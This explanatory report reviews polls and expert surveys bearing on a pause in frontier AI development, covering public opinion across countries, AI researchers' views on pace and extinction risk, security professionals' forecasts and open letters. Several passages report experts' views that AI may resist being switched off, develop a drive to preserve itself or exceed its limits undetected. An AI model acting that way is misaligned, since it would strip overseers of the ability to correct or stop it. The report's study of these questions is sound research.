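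Besides the ballots, Krueger cites polls in which a pause was popular across the political spectrum, and says that 70% of Democrats support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. "Until Congress acts" is much like Verasight's "until stronger regulations are in place", so a voter who mainly wants Congress to act has a good reason to say yes. Krueger's claim that voters would accept a pause is well supported, but not his claim that they were asking for one in November.

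### Other countries

Nearly all of these surveys are American, but a treaty would also need support elsewhere. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Stanford HAI reports that 59% said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, while 52% said the products made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

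Nervousness can grow quickly even where people like AI. In India it rose by 14 points in a year, while excitement rose by two.

Trust in government to regulate AI varies even more between countries. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's figure was 81%. This may be a problem for any American pause that depends on a new federal department. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. In a separate Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

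Stanford HAI warns that the University of Melbourne's online survey of 47 countries may include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, although the differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI. It did not ask about limits on training frontier models, which a person in Jakarta or Shanghai could want even if they are excited about a translation app.

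## What surveys of AI researchers and other experts find

Public surveys record what people want, but few respondents know much about training frontier models. Experts know more, though no single kind of expert knows everything needed to decide on a pause. AI developers know how quickly models are improving and what limits their progress, and risk researchers know how models misbehave and how well safeguards work. Diplomats and intelligence analysts are better placed to judge whether China would keep an agreement, and economists to estimate what a delay would cost. To forecast AI's economic effects, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists separately from 52 experts on AI industry and policy.

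AI experts do not always predict AI progress well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best models to solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Results soon after the survey closed suggested that these forecasts were much too low.

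The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of predicting events. The institute asked them when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

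### What AI researchers say about pace

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the most direct evidence on pace, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question was what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

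| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

In total, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster progress. The researchers answered seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, but the peer-reviewed version of the paper did not appear until October 2025, which can make the result look more recent than it is.

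The survey question did not mention a pause, although The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* presents the result as an undecided answer to whether AI development needs one. Someone who wanted a six-month halt could have chosen "somewhat slower" or even "current speed", because six months makes little difference over five years. Supporters of a long halt probably chose "much slower", which only 5% of respondents picked.

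The question also specified that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so researchers did not have to worry about a rival getting ahead. Even so, only about a third wanted slower progress, which means that researchers in 2023 had reasons besides competition for not supporting a slowdown.

Many of them still took the danger seriously. The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, so some researchers must have wanted both faster progress and more work on safety.

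The largest survey of AI researchers seems at first to contradict this. In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed people who had written papers on AI and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, only 3.4% named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only about 60 people were most worried that AI was moving too fast, and about 40 that progress might slow down.

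O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in politics and the media. The figure shows that few researchers rank extinction first, but a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening.

The researchers counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), human disempowerment (1.0%) and unspecified safety problems (1.6%) separately from existential risk. Together the four categories cover at most 10% of the answers (slightly less if some answers fell into more than one), which is close to the figure for malicious use.

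Question format makes a similar difference for jobs. In the 2023 survey, 47% considered it an important concern that automation might leave most people economically powerless, while a year later 7.1% named jobs as their greatest worry.

In the London survey, 54% of the researchers thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater (Tech Brew, 2025). They responded before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering (Tech Brew, 2025).

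O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Researchers were much more likely to agree if they thought it was inevitable that people would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. But these researchers were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% did, compared with 1% of the others).

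### Researchers who study automated AI research

A smaller study found much more alarm. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would make other dangers worse by speeding up everything else.

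Those 20 are not evidence that 80% of AI researchers agree. The interviewers found seven participants through papers on self-improving AI and similar subjects, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who choose to work on a subject are more likely than their colleagues to think it important. The third author, David Krueger, campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. But the team sought out people who disagreed, and it does not claim to have found a consensus.

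The interviews are more useful for showing how the participants reasoned. Sixteen of the 25 doubted that AI progress would become explosive, for technical reasons such as limited computing power. At least 11 must therefore have considered automated research a severe risk while doubting that it would lead to explosive progress.

Researchers at the leading companies were more likely than academics to see a clear path to automation. One former company researcher attributed this to having seen earlier objections fail while working inside a company. A doctoral student said that academics who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. Each side may be right about the other's incentives, and the interviews can't show whose forecast is better.

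The participants agreed much less about what to do. They were split on red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. A forecasting researcher said that the more precisely someone defines such a limit, the less it tracks the danger that prompted it. For example, a limit on a test score is easy to check, but a dangerous model might score below it. Another participant said that a limit set too early could hold back useful work, and one set too late would be useless. Almost everyone favoured making companies more open about their work, a much milder measure than a pause.

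### Security and foreign policy professionals

People who work in national security know less than AI researchers about training models but more about enforcing rules and responding to emergencies. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them in the United States for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Most had worked in government, for a median of ten years.

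The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

The survey also asked people how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% gave an estimate at or above their own limit. That figure includes people whose estimate equalled their limit, though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most respondents think the risk exceeds it. Only one in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more, so many people's limits must have been below 10%.

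According to the foreword, respondents leaned towards caution when weighing speed against safety, and would not prioritize general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. A person can hold both views without wanting a pause.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, supported the survey. The think tank recruited respondents through professional networks and acknowledges that it may have overrepresented people who consider AI an important policy issue. But the survey closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain the respondents' concern.

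The respondents' practical judgments are probably the most useful part of the survey. When asked about the main gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of the response. 26% thought operators would find it difficult or impossible to detect an AI agent exceeding its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour. Another 48% thought this would depend entirely on how people had set the system up.

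Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describe a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey that asked foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. The experts thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. These predictions reveal little about what the experts want, since someone who wants a treaty can still expect governments to wait for a disaster.

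### Experts who did not answer

Most of the experts whom researchers invite to these surveys never take part.

| People invited | Period | Number invited | Number included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI venues | October 2023 | Nearly 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) |
| Authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 (4%) |
| Researchers for interviews on automation | August–September 2025 | 182 | 25 (14%) |
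| US national security practitioners | April–July 2026 | 350 | 111 (32%) |

The University College London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey, while the 4% in the table includes only the people whose answers the team analysed.

A low response rate can bias a survey's results if the people who don't answer think differently from those who do. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for the 2023 survey and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstated researchers' concern.

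Grace and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by paying people to take part and revealing little about the subject in advance. They also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so the survey did not mainly attract people with a long-standing interest in the subject. But these checks can miss differences of opinion between people with similar backgrounds, such as a professor who is worried about AI and one at the same university who is not.

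The near tie on pace among respondents is compatible with a clear lead for either side among everyone invited, even if response rates differed only moderately. If researchers who wanted slower progress were one and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else, then about 26% of all those invited wanted slower progress and 44% wanted faster. If those who wanted faster progress were instead one and a half times as likely to respond, the figures would be about 40% slower and 30% faster.

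The national security survey has the highest response rate in the table, but it may not be the most representative, because its organisers chose whom to invite from people they knew or had heard about. The response rate does not measure any bias in that choice.

### Why experts disagree

Severin Field, who led the 2025 interviews, had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their views on risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that their answers formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. Experts in the other cluster saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

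These beliefs were closely related to the pace people wanted. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who wanted to build AGI soon, but not as fast as possible, averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted to build it averaged 1.8. The disagreement over pace is therefore partly about how advanced AI will behave. Experiments can help answer that question, although today's models may be a poor guide to far more capable ones.

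Many experts knew little about the research on this question. One of its central ideas is instrumental convergence, which lies behind Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that AI with almost any goal would resist being switched off. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, which covers ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, only 15% thought people could always use the off switch, compared with 41% of the others.

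Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people's views on the risk could also affect how much of the research they read. Those who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and those who find the first few papers unconvincing have little reason to continue.

The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. When Field gave the experts a short text to read, in some cases a warning about AI by a well-known researcher, their opinions barely changed. A short text can't cover a whole literature, but a larger change would have been better evidence for Field's explanation.

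The two camps overlap. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Campaigners on either side could truthfully count those people as supporters.

### Why signatures are not a poll

People often cite open letters as evidence of what experts think. Thousands of researchers signed the two well-known letters about AI risk in 2023. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the many critics who did not. Some suspected prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors, and others said the letters ignored harms that AI was already causing. The lists of signatories don't show how many researchers read the letters and rejected them for such reasons.

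The same limitation applies to the July 2026 letter in which employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Its 1,386 signatories would be a majority of 2,500 employees but less than 3% of 50,000. The right total depends on whether one counts only researchers and engineers or also lawyers, salespeople and everyone else.

Even an agreed total would not explain why the others didn't sign. Some may have disagreed with the letter, thought it too weak, feared for their jobs or never seen it. Pressure could also lead people to sign. Dario Amodei signed, which may have made signing easier for people at Anthropic than for those at a company whose chief executive had not.

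Signatories also have to accept a letter's whole text, so people who want quite different policies may sign the same letter. Many who signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause turned out to want something else. In a survey, an employee could support a slowdown only if China joined, or support the tools but oppose using them soon.

Signatures have one advantage over survey answers, which people can give anonymously and without risk. These employees publicly supported preparations that could one day slow their own companies down. Their signatures are good evidence of serious concern inside the industry, including among senior people, but they do not show that most employees share the concern, or that the concerned employees want a slowdown now.

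An independent pollster could find out what technical staff at AI companies think by choosing them at random from each company, promising them anonymity and publishing how many refused. The companies would have to provide lists of their staff. The pollster could then ask separately about a pause, a slower pace and the conditions for each.

### Risk estimates and value judgments

Experts are most useful on questions of fact, such as which failures are likely and which safeguards would work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China what the risks are and how best to address each one. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, but says experts in the two countries might unexpectedly agree on some points. Such a survey could also cover how much a two-year delay would reduce each risk, since the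 case for a pause largely depends on that.

Expert estimates of when AI will reach a given ability are rough. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047. Other researchers in the same survey were asked about every occupation instead, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. A policy is therefore a poor one if it makes sense only when an expert estimate is exactly right.

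Better estimates would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Two national security officials might agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5%, but one might accept a risk of up to 10% and the other no more than 1%. They may differ over how to weigh future generations against people who are ill now, or how much danger one group may impose on another for the sake of a benefit.

Knowing how a model works gives a researcher no special authority on those questions. Researchers also have a stake in the answers, since a pause could end the projects that pay them, and a warning about AI could bring funding to those who study its dangers. Societies already divide this work in other fields. Engineers estimate how likely a dam is to fail, but the government decides how low that chance must be and answers for that decision to the people living downstream.
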